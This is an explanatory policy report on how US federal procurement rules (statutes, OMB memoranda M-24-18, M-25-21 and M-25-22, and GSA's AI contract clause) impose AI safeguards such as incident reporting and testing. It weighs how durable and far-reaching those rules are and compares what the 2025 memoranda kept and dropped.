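# Federal procurement requirements as a durable channel for AI safeguards

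## How the US government buys AI and who sets the terms

Federal procurement is how US government agencies buy goods and services from private companies. They now regularly buy artificial intelligence (AI). Agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The Department of Veterans Affairs is acquiring deep-learning models for health care, and the Department of Defense is acquiring computer vision for reconnaissance units.

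A procurement requirement is a condition that a government buyer places on a product or its seller. A regulation, by contrast, binds firms whether or not they sell to the government. Many procurement requirements for AI are safeguards, which are measures intended to reduce harm, such as testing, documentation, incident reporting, human oversight or limits on use. The value of a safeguard depends a good deal on what kind of document contains it and who signs that document.

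Suppose an agency that pays benefits buys an AI assistant to answer the public's questions about eligibility. After a software update, the assistant starts telling some eligible people that they do not qualify. The agency would want the seller to report the malfunction at once. Whether the seller must do so depends on a chain of documents, from acts of Congress down to the contract.

### From statute to signed contract

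The highest-level rules come from two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to send every agency a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following it. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 gave OMB a year to develop an "initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts align with the earlier guidance, protect privacy and civil rights, and settle who owns and secures government data. Both laws appear in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*. They instruct government officials and do not require sellers to report malfunctions. A 2024 Senate bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, would have required "adverse impact reporting" in AI contracts, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-291*, but Congress did not enact it.

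Statutes are the hardest layer to undo, but these two give limited support. OMB missed both deadlines, issuing the general memorandum in March 2024 instead of September 2021 and the contracting guidance in September 2024 instead of December 2023. The contracting provision also expires on 23 December 2027, while the duty to update the general memorandum runs into the mid-2030s. After 2027 the contracting provision would no longer oblige OMB to issue purchasing rules. OMB could probably still do so, since its reply to comments on the 2024 memorandum also relied on a "longstanding authority to establish binding government-wide policies" on information technology (OMB 2024).

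An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch that a later president can revoke with a signature. The order behind the present rules is the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which President Trump signed weeks before the end of his first term. It set principles for AI outside national security and defence, and a process for turning them into common guidance. It stayed in force under President Biden, Congress told OMB in 2022 to consider its principles, and OMB still cites it. For the benefits assistant, the order means that the agency should use AI that is safe and secure, but it places no obligations on the seller.

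OMB turns such principles into instructions through memoranda, which bind federal agencies but not companies. The two current memoranda date from April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. They replaced two 2024 memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18. OMB had presented M-24-18 as the "initial means" that Congress wanted. M-25-22 only partly addresses the malfunction case. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, but OMB only encourages agencies to require that vendors monitor performance and correct unacceptable behaviour. An agency could apparently leave out a reporting duty and still comply, provided it could monitor the system itself.

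Terms that bind companies usually start in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal buying. The FAR Council writes it. Its members are the head of OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy and officials from the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government. Agencies add their own supplements, such as GSA's GSAR. Changing these rules normally means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final text. To use new wording at once, an agency can issue a class deviation, which is an authorised departure from the regulation for a whole class of contracts.

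Agencies have relied heavily on deviations since April 2025, when the president ordered a rewrite of the FAR to remove most text that no statute requires. The FAR Council published model wording, agencies adopted it by deviation, and formal rulemaking followed. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reported the first four proposed rules, which came out in June 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* described the next batch, which covers 16 parts of the FAR. The FAR Council and agencies can also add an entirely new condition this way. In March 2026 the president signed an executive order directing agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity activities. The FAR Council changed its model wording, and GSA changed its deviation to match, without waiting for a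 formal rule.

The FAR Council has been slower on AI. In late October 2026, industry and legal experts were still urging it to set standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). GSA moved first, issuing a class deviation with a clause on large language models that its contracting staff had to start using by 19 October 2026. Each of these deviations stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the GSAR, according to the memorandum that sets them out (GSA, 2026).

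The benefits agency does get definite notice deadlines. The contractor must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). It has seven days to give notice of a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the outputs less truthful (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The bad update in the example would seem to count as such a change, but a fault present in the assistant since delivery might not, because nothing changed.

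Even then, the clause does not bind a company until it is part of a contract the company has signed. The contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change and end a federal contract, is responsible for adding it. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said, "The contracting officer must insert the clause". Once the contract is signed, the company is contractually required to report, and it may lose the contract if it doesn't.

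### How terms get into a contract

A purchase usually begins with a solicitation, a document describing what an agency wants and on what terms. Companies make offers, and the agency evaluates them and awards a contract. Agencies can shorten this process by ordering from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors whose prices and terms GSA has already settled. A clause in the Schedule therefore applies to purchases by many agencies. GSA planned to add its AI clause there in an update scheduled for 6 November 2026. GAO noted that the president ordered agencies in 2025 to consolidate procurement in GSA and to prefer commercial products, which should lead agencies to buy more AI through the Schedule.

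New rules reach existing contracts slowly. Changes to the GSAR apply to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. For a contract already running, GSA lets the contracting officer add the new terms by modification, but "with appropriate consideration", meaning the company should get something of value in return. Many contracts also give the government an option to extend them after a first period, and new rules can take effect when it does. OMB applied M-25-22 to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to any option exercised after that point. If the benefits agency had signed in early 2025 with yearly options, the new purchasing rules would have applied to the assistant from its first extension.

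The lag applies to removing a clause as well as adding one. If GSA rescinded its clause tomorrow, the wording would remain in contracts already signed until they ended or the parties amended them.

Before the assistant goes live, it also needs an authorisation to operate, which is a senior agency official's decision to accept the system's security risks. OMB repeats this requirement in M-25-22, but the requirement comes from general information-security law and would continue without any AI memorandum. The authorisation is a check before use, however, and does not by itself require the seller to report later malfunctions.

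Congress has allowed certain agencies to use other transaction agreements, which bypass the FAR. The Defense Department uses them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. These agreements do not always include the protections that come by default in a FAR contract, so officials have to decide which ones to write in. They would have to remember to add a duty to report malfunctions, for example.

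### When the developer is not the seller

Unlike in the example so far, the company selling the assistant often did not build the model inside it. An agency may order from a reseller, or use the model through a cloud platform that hosts several developers' products. The government then has a contract with the reseller or the cloud company, known as the prime contractor. The government may have no contract with the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, even though only the developer may know why the model began to fail.

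The usual remedy is flowdown, a duty on the prime contractor to impose a clause on its subcontractors. In June 2026 GSA proposed to extend its AI requirements through the whole supply chain, including to developers who "may not be party to the prime contract" (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). According to Will, the final version applies flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a model runs entirely on a cloud company's servers, its developer may never handle such data. The duty to report would then stop at the cloud company, which can pass on only what it notices or what its private agreement with the developer entitles it to know.

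Software companies also usually offer their own standard licences and terms of service, which federal buyers call commercial supplier agreements. These terms might barely cover malfunctions, or might disclaim the company's responsibility for them. GSA's final clause takes precedence over any supplier terms that conflict with it. Without such a rule, the seller's terms might govern what happens when the benefits agency's assistant fails.

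### Rules for agencies and rules for sellers

OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI rather than what companies must supply. A footnote describes its reach as "only agencies' own use of AI". The two kinds of rule can look alike, but the difference matters for any claim about influence over developers.

The strictest part of M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or critical services. The assistant would probably qualify if officials relied on its answers to decide claims. The agency would then have to follow minimum risk management practices, which include testing the system before deployment and assessing its likely effects, or stop using it. A malfunction might therefore oblige the agency to switch the assistant off,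 but M-25-21 doesn't require the seller to explain what went wrong.

Under M-25-22, agencies must include contract terms that secure compliance with the minimum practices, and should ask vendors for enough information to complete the assessment. This puts some pressure on vendors, but less than it might, because OMB allows an agency with no access to the code, model or data to test the service by querying it and observing the answers. A developer can permit this without revealing anything about how it built the model.

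Each agency has a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) responsible for its use of AI and for compliance with these memoranda. At the largest agencies the CAIO must be a senior executive, who may also hold another post such as chief information officer. A CAIO can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. OMB chairs a council of CAIOs that shares templates and coordinates agencies' work. The council expires in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. The CAIO's role does not include signing contracts, so if the benefits agency's CAIO wants a stronger reporting duty than GSA's clause provides, the contracting officer has to write it in and the company has to accept it.

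### Purchases outside the memoranda

M-25-22 covers the benefits assistant, but much other federal AI falls outside it. Congress exempted the intelligence community from the 2022 Act, and OMB exempts it from M-25-22. OMB also exempts AI bought as a component of a national security system (a military or intelligence information system as defined in statute). The Defense Department as a whole is not exempt, so the rules can still cover an AI tool for its ordinary office work, though not the same model inside a military intelligence system.

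OMB's memorandum also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI. It gives agencies a two-part test: the product must be widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling and suggests phrases would likely be exempt, but one that an agency uses mainly for its AI would likely be covered. GSA's clause, by contrast, expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so an office suite could be exempt from OMB's memorandum and still be subject to GSA's contract terms.

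The last main exemption is for AI that a contractor uses incidentally, for instance when a consultant drafts a report with a chatbot that the contract did not call for. OMB tells agencies to consider whether to require contractors to disclose such use, but it does not require agencies to apply the rest of M-25-22 to it.

### Durability and reach

Procurement requirements differ in durability and reach. Durability is whether a requirement lasts after the administration that wrote it leaves office. Reach is how far it extends beyond the agency, past the reseller and the cloud platform, to the frontier developer and how it builds its models. A requirement may have one without the other. For example, a reporting clause could stay in force for twenty years but bind only resellers.

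People who say a rule "survived" can mean three different things. Formal survival means the rule still exists, content survival means its requirements are unchanged, and behavioural survival means firms keep up the practice after the rule ends. Suppose a new administration kept the reporting clause, including its number and title, but changed the deadline from 72 hours to "a reasonable time". The clause would survive formally, but its content would not. If GSA then rescinded the clause and the seller of the benefits assistant kept reporting malfunctions within three days because its other customers had come to expect it, that would be behavioural survival.

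## Arguments for and against purchasing rules outlasting regulation

The United States has little federal regulation of AI developers. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a bipartisan proposal in the House, would require transparency and third-party audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. It was still a discussion draft in June 2026, according to ML Strategies, a government-relations firm. Purchasing rules are further along, since Congress legislated on them in 2020 and 2022 and OMB's memoranda have already been through one change of president.

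The argument that purchasing rules will outlast regulation combines legal claims about what a new administration can undo with political claims about what it would want to undo. The argument depends mostly on the political claims, because most AI purchasing rules are legally quite easy to reverse.

### What Congress requires

An administration that dislikes its predecessor's guidance cannot simply withdraw it, because Congress requires OMB to issue some. Events in early 2025 fit this claim. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. A few days later he told OMB to revise the two AI memoranda, and OMB replaced both. In M-25-22, OMB cites the same provision of the Advancing American AI Act that it had cited for M-24-18.

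However, the Acts specify what OMB's guidance must discuss but let OMB decide how strong to make it. The 2020 Act requires OMB's memorandum to "recommend approaches" to removing barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, and to "identify best practices" for dealing with discriminatory bias. OMB could meet those duties with a list of suggestions. Neither Act requires an agency to stop using AI that fails its checks.

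The statutes may explain why a memorandum still exists, but they don't explain why its toughest requirement, which has a different origin, survived. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the instruction to set minimum practices to Executive Order 14110. OMB kept the minimum practices, and the duty to stop using AI that doesn't meet them, after the president revoked the order.

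The duties also expire at different times, and the one that deals most directly with contracts is among the first to expire. A third law, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*, covers purchasing officials.

| Duty | Who must act | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Run a centre that advises agencies on acquiring and using AI | GSA | Ended 27 December 2025 |
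| Keep AI contracts in line with OMB guidance, privacy and civil rights | OMB | 23 December 2027 |
| Publish inventories of AI uses | Agencies, except the Defense Department | About February 2028 |
| Train purchasing staff in AI | OMB | October 2032 |
| Update the general AI memorandum every two years | OMB | Mid-2030s |

Even the longest-lasting duty leaves OMB fairly broad discretion. The 2020 Act required OMB to publish a draft of the first general memorandum for public comment, but it does not require this for later updates.

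### Why agencies need instructions whoever is president

Friedler and Selbst have another explanation for the continuity. The 2020 executive order says that government AI should be "accurate, reliable, and effective", which is too general to tell the benefits agency how to test its assistant. But OMB could not write separate rules for each of the 2,000 or more uses of AI that agencies reported in 2024, which included detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide.

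Somebody therefore has to write instructions that are concrete enough for agencies to follow and for OMB to check, but general enough to cover AI uses as different as those involving bullfrogs and veterans. Friedler and Selbst call such documents "intermediate instruments". Microsoft has one for its own AI principles, which suggests that the need comes from running a large organisation, whatever its politics. A president who wants agencies to use far more AI needs such a document about as much as one who worries about the risks.

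This is a good reason to expect some memorandum to survive, but a weaker reason to expect any particular safeguard to survive. Friedler and Selbst describe Canada's alternative, in which officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score for each AI system. A higher score brings more procedural requirements and more senior approval, but good answers about mitigation lower the score, so officials can offset one risk by reducing another. If OMB switched to a similar design, agencies would still have their operating instructions, but they might no longer have to stop using a system that failed a single minimum practice.

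The need may also be less pressing than the theory implies. Agencies managed without OMB's first memorandum for the two and a half years it was late. They had the 2020 order and some guidance on inventories, and they were using much less AI than they do now.

The continuity could also have more ordinary causes. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge in a footnote that some of the same people worked on AI policy under both presidents. Lynne Parker, for example, held posts in the White House science office under Biden and in both Trump administrations. Officials may also have wanted to avoid writing a memorandum from scratch. Friedler and Selbst still think the structural need was an important cause, but a single change of president is too little evidence to separate it from the others. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum whose legacy the article assesses.

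Their argument mainly concerns the memoranda on using AI. It applies to purchasing indirectly, through the contract terms that M-25-22 requires for high-impact AI. This link could strengthen or weaken contract requirements. If OMB weakened the minimum practices, contracts would have to secure less, even if the purchasing memorandum stayed the same.

### What signed contracts preserve

How much of a withdrawn rule remains in force through signed contracts depends on how many contracts agencies sign before the withdrawal.

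OMB memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), had very little time to affect purchasing. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024, seven weeks before the inauguration, to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance. For other AI, it covered only solicitations and contract extensions from 23 March 2025, 180 days after its release. OMB replaced it on 3 April, so it applied to ordinary AI purchases for about eleven days.

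Even where the terms did get into contracts, they are less secure than they look. Changing a signed contract generally requires both parties to agree, but this protects the seller more than the public. If a new administration wanted to drop the 72-hour reporting duty from the benefits agency's contract, the seller would probably be glad to sign. The need for consent is an obstacle mainly when the government wants to add a duty. An agency could also leave the wording alone and ignore late reports.

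Administrations do try to change existing contracts. In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies to add principles of truthfulness and political neutrality in AI outputs to new contracts and, where possible, to existing ones, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A later administration could remove terms the same way.

### How hard each legal form is to reverse

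The table below ranks the legal forms from hardest to easiest to reverse.

| Legal form | Who can reverse it | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | A new act, or waiting for an expiry date |
| Notice-and-comment rule, such as a FAR amendment | The FAR Council or the agency | A published proposal, public comments and a final rule with reasons |
| Class deviation | The agency that issued it | A new agency memorandum, possibly with public comment |
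| OMB memorandum | OMB's director | A new memorandum, which the 2020 Act requires for general AI guidance |
| Single contract term | The contracting officer and the seller | A signed modification, or the end of the contract |

Federal regulations that bind companies usually come from a statute or a notice-and-comment rule. The main AI purchasing safeguards come from OMB memoranda and GSA's class deviation, which rank lower in the table. On legal grounds alone, regulation should therefore last longer. Purchasing safeguards would lose this disadvantage if Congress put them into a permanent statute.

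Notice and comment works slightly differently for purchasing. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal rulemaking, exempts matters relating to contracts, but section 1707 of the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title has its own comment requirement. It applies to policies on spending appropriated funds if they have a significant effect outside the issuing agency's internal procedures or impose a significant cost or administrative burden on contractors. The agency must publish the proposal, take comments for at least 30 days and normally wait 60 days from publication before the policy takes effect. It can shorten the wait to 30 days in compelling circumstances. If the matter is too urgent for these steps, an official can waive them, but the policy is then temporary and the agency must still invite comments.

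Section 1707 covers any "procurement policy", including amendments, so calling a document a class deviation would not obviously exempt it. The same reasoning might apply to withdrawing a deviation. But in practice, an administration in a hurry could presumably remove an AI clause by issuing a deviation first, as agencies did to adopt the FAR rewrite. Even a full comment period would delay the removal by only a few months, although a court could later review whether the administration's reasons were adequate.

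The ranking shows how much effort it takes to reverse a rule, not how long the rule will last. The 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI, one of the easiest documents to revoke, has already lasted longer than the five years Congress gave its own contracting provision. Friedler and Selbst think Congress "hardened" the order by citing it in the 2022 Act, and that agencies hardened it further under President Biden by building plans and inventories around it. By contrast, the December 2025 memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it, so a successor who opposed it would only have to wait.

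### Who could defend a purchasing rule

A rule that is easy to reverse may still last if someone is willing and able to defend it, but M-24-18 gave outsiders little means to do so. In a footnote, Young wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". A person whom the benefits assistant wrongly turned away could not rely on the memorandum in court, nor could a company that had built its product around the requirements.

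Under the same footnote, if a court blocked part of the memorandum, the rest should stay in force. OMB was preparing for lawsuits by opponents, but it gave supporters no right to sue. A FAR rule would be stronger in this respect because a company that loses a competition can protest that the agency broke a procurement regulation, which gives rivals a commercial reason to police the rule.

The remaining defenders of an OMB memorandum are mostly inside the government. Until December 2027, OMB must brief congressional committees every year on how it is carrying out the contracting provision, and GAO can audit agencies' work. These briefings and audits can draw attention to a weakened rule but cannot restore it. Chief AI Officers have a stake in the memoranda that define their jobs, but they work for the administration that might want to change those memoranda.

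### When a policy creates its own supporters

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy changes the politics around it. Paul Pierson described the main mechanisms in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives people resources and encourages them to make commitments that are hard to undo. For example, workers who expect a public pension may save less, which gives them good reason to oppose cuts. A policy also affects what people notice, and they are unlikely to defend a benefit if they can't see it or don't know where it came from.

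Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some reforms last and others unravel. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, airlines reorganised their networks around hub airports, and low-cost carriers that depended on the new freedom grew. Reversing it would have meant rebuilding an agency and fighting much of the industry. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, was less durable. No comparable group had a stake in keeping the tax code simple, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

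In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer blamed failures of feedback on weak policy design, inadequate institutional support and poor timing. M-24-18 seems to have had all three problems. It gave outsiders no rights, it relied on officials who answer to the president, and it came out six weeks before an election that the president's party lost.

Sellers are the most plausible supporters of AI purchasing terms. Suppose the benefits assistant's seller has hired a team to meet a clause requiring it to detect and report malfunctions within 72 hours. It might want GSA to keep the clause so that a cheaper competitor would need a team too. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) favour using procurement to govern AI, but warn in *AI Governance through Markets* that the cost of complying with defence purchasing rules can keep companies out of the market. That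 is bad for the government as a buyer, but it gives established sellers a reason to defend the rules.

Compliance spending gives sellers a reason to defend a requirement only if the spending is specific to federal sales and hard to recover. The December 2025 memorandum, for example, calls for model cards, which describe how a developer trained and evaluated a model. A developer that already publishes them for all its customers would lose nothing if OMB stopped asking for them. More expensive requirements could create stronger supporters, but only after sellers had paid to comply, and until then they would have strong reason to resist. If a rule changes with each administration, sellers may never make that investment, since they will hesitate to spend money on a requirement they expect to disappear.

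Companies that sell software for documenting and monitoring AI, such as IBM and DataRobot, also benefit when agencies have to prove compliance. Newer AI vendors benefit from M-25-22's terms on data portability and interoperability, which make it easier for agencies to switch suppliers. These vendors might lobby hard to keep those terms without caring much about testing or incident reports.

The people who gain most from the safeguards are those whom a faulty system would harm. They are numerous and unorganised, and many would never learn that AI played a part in a decision about them, especially now that OMB has dropped the 2024 requirement to notify people whom AI had negatively affected. On Pierson's account, such people are unlikely to form a constituency. Feedback could still develop around GSA's clause, which applies directly to sellers, but they have had to deal with it only since October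 2026.

### Whether purchasing rules avoid a political fight

The last claim is that purchasing rules provoke less opposition. Tomei and colleagues note that critics attack AI regulation as anti-competitive and bad for growth. A purchasing requirement is easier to present as a customer's choice because a company that dislikes it can decline the sale. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, describe years of bipartisan federal efforts to govern the use of AI. President Trump signed the 2020 Act, and President Biden signed the two from 2022.

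However, this is a comparison of purchasing laws that required almost nothing of sellers with more demanding proposals for regulation. The AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act also passed as parts of much larger bills, a year-end spending package and the annual defence authorisation respectively, so the votes for them are weak evidence of support for AI safeguards.

Congress has been more reluctant to pass bills that would affect sellers. The *PREPARED for AI Act* defined an "adverse incident" broadly, covering malfunctions that led even indirectly to harm to people's rights or safety. Its original text would also have created a council of Chief AI Officers by statute, according to the version that a Senate committee sent to the full Senate. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

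Purchasing rules can also include content that the other party dislikes. A future Democratic administration might well want to remove the December 2025 memorandum's principle of political neutrality, for example. A safeguard in the same memorandum, such as the documentation requirement, could be lost with it.

Later attempts to put purchasing safeguards into law have made little progress. Representative Ted Lieu drafted an amendment on standards for testing the AI that agencies acquire, with recommendations to every agency head on managing its risks (U.S. Congress, 2025). In April 2026, he and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a broad AI bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It went to seven committees, including the one that handles federal procurement. Like any pending bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not enacted it by then.

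The annual defence bill is a more promising vehicle, because Congress passes one every year and used it to enact the Advancing American AI Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. But section 803 of the House text could make AI safeguards harder to impose. It would limit which acquisition-regulation clauses apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a July comparison of the two bills. Companies sell many AI models as commercial products, so section 803 might keep some future AI clauses out of defence contracts. If it became law, a later administration would need Congress to remove that limit and could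 not do so by memorandum.

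## What was kept and dropped when the 2024 memoranda were replaced

*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) called the continuity between OMB's 2024 memoranda and their 2025 replacements "more striking than the change". That describes the memorandum on AI use fairly well. The memorandum on purchasing kept most of the terms that protect an agency as a customer but dropped most of those calling for developers to show how they had trained and tested their models.

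### The memoranda on using AI

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's earlier memorandum on AI use, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The new memorandum is about a third shorter, with roughly 9,700 words compared with 14,700 by Friedler and Selbst's count.

The new memoranda keep much of the 2024 structure. Every agency must still have a Chief AI Officer, and every agency outside defence and intelligence must still publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The waiver rules are nearly identical. The officer can waive a minimum practice on the same two grounds as before, must confirm each waiver every year, and must publish a summary of each one. OMB already required publication in 2024, although Brookings presents it as new.

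The rule that agencies must stop using AI that fails the minimum practices also survived, but with a long interruption. It took effect under M-24-10 on 1 December 2024. About four months later, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to implement the new version.

M-25-21 also makes the minimum practices easier to avoid. Both memoranda list uses that OMB presumes to be risky, and the current list includes deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits. In 2024, only the CAIO could decide that a listed use did not qualify as risky, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system. OMB now lets "an appropriate agency official" decide, with written notice to the CAIO. The CAIO can overrule the official, and the agency must still publish a summary of the decision.

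Pilot programmes are newly exempt from the minimum practices. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the CAIO must certify it, and people should be able to opt out when possible. M-24-10 had exempted only controlled testing and the evaluation of possible purchases. The benefits agency could now try its assistant on real claimants for a few months without completing every minimum practice first.

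OMB also merged two categories of AI. M-24-10 had separated safety-impacting AI, such as systems that control critical infrastructure, from rights-impacting AI, such as systems that help decide who receives benefits. Both had to meet a common set of practices, and rights-impacting AI had to meet extra ones on discrimination, public consultation, notice, appeals and opting out. M-25-21 has one high-impact category with one set of practices. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the merger barely changed which systems the rules cover, although OMB removed election systems and many uses in education from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

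When OMB merged the categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, it extended some of the extra protections to every high-impact system and weakened or dropped others. Human review and appeals now cover both kinds of AI, though only "when appropriate". Agencies no longer have to consult affected communities, but they must give people a way to send feedback. OMB dropped the right to choose a human instead of the AI and the requirement to notify people whom AI had harmed.

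### What happened to the provisions on bias

The provisions on bias changed more than any others in the memorandum on use. M-24-10 required agencies to test whether rights-impacting AI performed differently for different demographic groups. OMB also advised them to check whether the model could use other attributes as stand-ins for protected characteristics such as race or age. Agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions.

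M-25-21 never uses the words "bias" or "equity", as Friedler and Selbst point out. Agencies must still monitor for effects that may violate civil-rights laws. Their impact assessments must describe any data about legally protected groups and any planned steps against harms such as unlawful discrimination.

Suppose the benefits assistant gives wrong answers to older claimants twice as often as to younger ones. M-24-10 would have required the agency to look for that gap and reduce it, but under M-25-21 the agency could argue that the gap is legal and leave it alone. Friedler and Selbst add that a 2025 executive order rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects even without intent. They consider that theory much more important for AI than the law on intentional discrimination, so a duty limited to unlawful discrimination may cover little under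 the present administration.

Some of the cuts may have only removed text that became repetitive when OMB merged the categories. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge this possibility but think OMB meant to narrow the protections, and the complete absence of two common words supports their view.

### The purchasing terms, one by one

Some terms in the 2024 purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, applied to rights- and safety-impacting AI. Others applied to "general use enterprise-wide generative AI", meaning a chatbot or similar system that an agency buys for many offices without knowing every way staff will use it. This category, which the table calls general-purpose AI, covered the general-purpose assistants that frontier developers sell.

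| Contract term | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Must, where practicable, for rights- and safety-impacting AI | No term | Dropped |
| Red-team results and fixes | Must, for general-purpose AI | No term | Dropped |
| Red-team documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Advice only | No term | Dropped |
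| Documents on how the developer trained the model | Must, for general-purpose AI | Advice to seek documents that aid transparency | Weakened |
| Watermarks or similar labels on realistic AI output | Must, for general-purpose AI | No term | Dropped |
| Results of tests for discrimination | Must, where appropriate, for rights- and safety-impacting AI | No term | Dropped |
| Testing on data the vendor cannot see | Should, where practicable, for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Should, for AI contracts generally | Kept and widened |
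| Performance standards before a new version | Should consider | Advice only | Kept as advice |
| Notice before the vendor adds new AI features | Should require | Should consider requiring | Weakened |
| Ban on training with agency data without consent | Should, as a best practice | Must include data-use terms, which should contain the ban | Strengthened |
| Freedom to disclose test results | Must protect | Must protect internal disclosure only | Weakened |

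The largest cut was the section on generative AI, which OMB removed entirely. M-24-18 had required vendors of general-purpose AI to document the results of their safety tests and the steps they took to fix problems. This included red-teaming by the vendor and by outside testers, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The documents had to be public where feasible, and Young wanted enough detail for agencies to understand the technical basis of the conclusions and, if practicable, reproduce the results.

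M-24-18 was weaker on weapons risks. OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to cover nine categories of risk in the required documents, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. An agency could have complied fully and still bought a frontier model without asking whether it helped people make a nerve agent. OMB had also encouraged agencies in M-24-10 to ask for red-team results, but it left that advice out of M-25-21.

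The 72-hour rule was also quite flexible, since each agency decided what counted as a serious incident and a contract could replace the 72 hours with "a timely manner based on the severity of the incident". Even so, it would have put the benefits agency in a stronger position than M-25-22 does. The agency could have defined a serious malfunction to include wrong answers that made people lose their benefits, and the 72 hours would have started when the seller reasonably believed that one had occurred. GSA's clause later brought back the 72-hour period, but there it starts with a violation of the clause.

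Under M-24-18, contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested a system or what they found. M-25-22 narrowed this term by one word, protecting only "internally disclosing" the vendor's testing methods or the results. If the benefits agency found that its assistant failed a fifth of its test questions, the seller's contract could now stop it from telling the public. Published failures can damage a developer's reputation with all its customers, so the change removed one of the few ways a single agency's testing could influence the wider market.

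Two terms became stronger. Agencies must still use their own data in independent evaluations, and OMB now applies this requirement, and the advice to hide that data from the vendor, to AI contracts generally. The ban on training commercial models with agency data also moved closer to being mandatory, though it now covers only non-public data. Young had listed this ban as a best practice in the Biden-era memorandum, with wording that OMB largely reused, although Brookings describes it as absent from that memorandum.

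Most of the surviving terms protect the agency as a customer by helping it find out whether a product works, keep control of its data and switch to another seller. Most of the terms OMB dropped protected other people, such as viewers who might mistake a fake video for a real one, or victims of a weapon that a model had helped to build. The main exception is incident reporting, which OMB dropped even though an agency has an interest in learning that its own system has failed. OMB may have thought that regular monitoring would be enough. It also promised "playbooks" on generative AI and biometric systems, so some of the dropped material could return as advice.

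### Eleven days, then a gap

The general terms of M-24-18 applied for only 11 days, from 23 March 2025 until OMB rescinded it on 3 April. Few contracts can have met them, because an agency would have had to publish a solicitation, choose a seller and sign within those 11 days. An agency that put the terms into a solicitation in late March would probably no longer have had to keep them by the time it signed.

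M-25-22 had its own 180-day delay, which ran until 30 September 2025. OMB had withdrawn the old purchasing terms in April, so neither set applied between then and the end of the delay. OMB's AI purchasing terms therefore covered ordinary AI purchases for 11 of the 371 days between the signing of M-24-18 on 24 September 2024 and the date M-25-22 began to apply. Agencies still had to follow the general rules on privacy, security and competition.

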